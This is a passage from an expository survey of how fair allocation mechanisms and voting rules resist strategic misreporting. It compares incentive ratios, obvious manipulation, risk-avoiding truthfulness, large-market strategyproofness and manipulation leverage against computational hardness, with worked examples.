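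Wang and colleagues also simulated markets with 8 to 20 agents, the same number of items and random rankings. The manipulator wanted between two and six items and tried every order of them. On average, her best report gave her between 1.02 and 1.06 times the utility she got from reporting honestly. She had at most 720 orders to try, so computational difficulty did not keep her gains small. The expanded journal version, *Bounded incentives in manipulating the probabilistic serial rule* (2024), also describes the average incentive to manipulate as very small.

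The limit rises when there are more items than agents. Li, Sun and Xing (2024), in *Bounding the Incentive Ratio of the Probabilistic Serial Rule*, proved that for n agents and any number of items, the ratio is exactly

$$2 - \frac{1}{2^{n-1}}.$$

This is 1.5 for two agents, 1.75 for three and about 1.998 for ten. For two agents, Li and colleagues give an example with three items that the manipulator values at 1, 1 − ε and 0. The other agent ranks the second item first and the first item last. If the manipulator is honest, she gets all of her favourite and half of the worthless item. If she starts with her second choice, she gets half of it and still gets all of her favourite, so her utility rises from 1 to almost 1.5.

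### A cap or a temptation?

With a ratio of 2, an honest agent always gets more than half of what her best lie would have brought her, even if she knows nothing about the others. That can be reassuring, but Flammini and Gilbert, who had hoped to find that lying was not worth the effort, concluded that it "may often be worth it" because doubling one's utility is a significant improvement. Their reading is more convincing for drafts, since few people would pass up a chance to double the value of their share.

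For the probabilistic serial rule, the simulated averages are better evidence of protection than the ratio. Collecting everyone's rankings could easily take more effort than a gain of 2% to 6% is worth. But the averages come from random rankings, and the gains may differ when many people want the same items.

The incentive ratio also does not limit the harm to others. In the draft with the sequence A, B, A, suppose B values y at 1 and the other two items at almost nothing. A's lie less than doubles A's utility but eliminates almost all of B's. Flammini and Gilbert left open how much a single manipulator can reduce the agents' total utility.

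### Lies that do not look profitable

Peter Troyan and Thayer Morrill proposed another standard in 2020, which assumes that agents compare only best and worst cases. A lie is an obvious manipulation if it improves either the worst or the best outcome an agent could get across all possible reports by the others. A mechanism is not obviously manipulable if no such lie exists.

Psomas and Verma (2022) proved in *Fair and Efficient Allocations Without Obvious Manipulations* that round-robin meets this standard. An honest agent does best when everyone else ranks the items in the opposite order, because she then gets her favourites on all her turns, and no lie can improve on that. She does worst when everyone shares her ranking. If she lies in that case, she cannot get anything better on each turn than honesty would have given her, so lying cannot improve her worst case either.

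Suppose agents A and B pick in the order A, B, A in the original version of the draft, and A values x, y and z at 3, 2 and 1. If B prefers y to z and z to x, A gets 4 by honestly taking x first and 5 by taking y first. But 5 is the most she can get either way, since honesty also gets her 5 if B takes z. In the worst case, B takes the more valuable of the two items she leaves, and she gets 4 from honesty and 3 from the lie. The lie is therefore profitable against some opponents but not obvious, because its best case is no better than honesty's and its worst case is worse.

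Some other fair mechanisms fail this test, including one that chooses the allocation that maximizes the product of the agents' utilities. In an example from Psomas and Verma, three agents share four items, and agent 1 values them at 3.9, 3, 2 and 0.9. If she reports these values honestly, she may get only the third item, worth 2, but if she reports 2, 2, 1 and 1, she is certain to get items worth more than 2 to her. She can work this out without knowing anyone else's preferences.

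This standard's weakness is that people can consider more than extreme cases. The Harvard students successfully manipulated a mechanism similar to round-robin once they had a rough idea of which courses would fill.

### Lies that carry a risk

*It's Not All Black and White* (Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao, 2025) considers agents who lie only if the lie is safe, meaning that it never leaves them worse off than honesty, whatever the others report. A mechanism is risk-avoiding truthful if no safe lie is ever profitable.

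Agents often know some of the others' preferences, which can make a risky lie safe. Hartman and colleagues therefore define a mechanism's degree as the smallest number of other agents whose reports some agent must know to have a safe and profitable lie. If no amount of knowledge is enough, the mechanism is strategyproof and its degree is n, the number of agents.

Round-robin has a degree of 1 when there are between n + 1 and 2n items. In the example showing this, agent 1 picks first, values items a and b equally and gives everything else no value. If she is honest, a tie-breaking rule makes her take a. She knows only that agent 2 ranks b first and a last. If she takes a, agent 2 takes b. If she takes b, she loses nothing and may still get a on her next turn.

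This example depends on agent 1 liking a and b equally. If she liked a even slightly more, taking b first would be risky, because one of the agents she knows nothing about might take a. The exact degree is unknown when agents have strict rankings. Hartman and colleagues could show only that it is at most n − 2, which is 10 in a draft with 12 agents.

The degree counts the individual agents whose reports the manipulator knows, so it does not cover published totals. The Harvard students used such totals, in the form of demand figures, for their simple lie, which is safe in a large enough class.

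Hartman and colleagues also designed a mechanism that is envy-free up to one item and has a degree of n − 1, so an agent must know all the other reports before any lie is safe. The mechanism favours one agent and disadvantages another. A single binary digit in one agent's report can decide which agents these are, and the highest reported value determines which digit matters. An agent who changes her report therefore risks moving from the favoured position to the disadvantaged one. However, the mechanism has to solve an NP-hard problem to find the best fair allocation for the favoured agent.

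Considering safe lies can also help designers fix very vulnerable mechanisms. *Fair Allocation of Improvements* (Klein Elmalem, Gonen and Segal-Halevi, 2026) studies projects that demolish old blocks of flats and give the owners new ones. Owners judge fairness by how much their new flat improves on the old one, so if they are asked what the old flat is worth, exaggerating is always safe. The paper proposes asking instead how much they value features such as a high floor. Because both old and new flats can have these features, exaggerating their value can backfire. Under certain conditions, no safe and profitable lie remains.

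### Large markets

In a large market, one agent's report may have almost no effect on what is available to her. In *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, Azevedo and Budish (2016) call a mechanism strategyproof in the large if honesty is always best for an agent who takes the mechanism's "prices" as given. These can be actual prices or similar statistics, such as the times at which courses fill. The definition applies in the limit as the market grows. They also judge a lie by its average result over a probability distribution of the others' reports, instead of by its result against every possible combination of reports.

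The probabilistic serial rule does well by this standard when each agent receives one item. Wang and colleagues cite a 2010 result by Yeon-Koo Che and Fuhito Kojima, which implies that the incentive to lie disappears as the number of copies of each item grows. In the earlier example with three agents and three items, agent 1 gained by claiming to like b best. Suppose there are several copies of every agent and every item, and only one agent lies:

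| Copies of each agent and item | Expected value if honest | Expected value if she lies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.25 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 5.25 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 5.25 | 4.86 |
| Very many | 5.25 | 4.75 |

With only one copy, she makes b run out much sooner, so agent 2 has less time to eat a before she starts eating it. As the number of copies grows, this effect disappears and she only loses time she could have spent eating her favourite.

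The Harvard draft fails the same test, because the students' simple lie works even for someone who can't affect when courses fill. A large market therefore removes the incentive to lie only under some mechanisms, such as Budish and Cantillon's proxy draft.

### The price of a lie in extra votes

The incentive ratio needs numerical utilities, which voters' rankings do not provide. In *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?*, Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026) instead ask how many extra copies of her honest ballot a voter would need to guarantee a result at least as good as her best lie could achieve. They call this number the rule's manipulation leverage. If it is low, she may do better to bring a few like-minded neighbours to the polls than to work out a lie.

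For n voters and m candidates, the leverage is m − 2 under Borda, about half of n under plurality and n − 1 under the single transferable vote. With 101 voters and four candidates, that makes 2, 50 and 100 extra ballots. Berker and colleagues also proved that every rule that treats all voters equally and allows any candidate to win has a leverage of at least m − 2 for some number of voters.

Ranking by computational hardness reverses the order of two of these rules, since the single transferable vote is NP-hard for one voter to manipulate and Borda is easy. A designer who compared only hardness would choose the single transferable vote, even though a successful lie can gain a voter far more under it than under Borda.

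Berker and colleagues define their measure for voting, but a similar comparison is possible in a draft. In the original four-item example, agent 1's best lie gets her a bundle worth 7 instead of 6. If she had an extra turn immediately after her first, she could honestly take a and b, worth 9, so the lie is worth less to her than that extra turn.

### Comparison with hardness

These approaches differ from hardness in what they take for granted:

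| Approach | Depends on P ≠ NP? | Do faster computers weaken it? | What it assumes about agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational hardness | Yes | Yes, for a market of a given size | They stay honest if they cannot find a good lie |
| Low incentive ratio | No | No | A limited gain does not tempt them |
| No obvious manipulation | No | No | They compare only the best and worst cases |
| Risk-avoiding truthfulness | No | No | They refuse all risk and know few of the others' reports |
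| Strategyproofness in the large | No | No | They cannot influence "prices" and do not know the exact reports |
| Low manipulation leverage | No | No | They can recruit honest supporters instead of lying |

Faster computers would not affect the theorems behind the last five approaches, but software could undermine some of the assumptions about behaviour. A program that simulates a draft can reveal non-obvious lies, and one that collects other people's rankings can make risky lies safe. A low incentive ratio is more robust because it limits the gain even for a manipulator with perfect information and unlimited computing power.

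A designer can also combine hardness with a low incentive ratio. Tao and Yang argue that a small gain is less tempting if agents must first learn the others' preferences and then solve a hard problem, and Wang and colleagues make a similar point. But hardness does not lower the worst-case ratio for drafts, since a lie that nearly doubles an agent's utility can be easy to find when there are two agents and three items. For the combination to work in a particular setting, the lies agents can find quickly must bring only small gains, and a designer would have to show this.

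The probabilistic serial rule is protected from manipulation in several ways. The best lie is NP-hard to find in general, gains from lying were small in simulations, and the incentive to lie disappears when there are many copies of each item. Psomas and Verma showed that a lottery based on the rule is not obviously manipulable.
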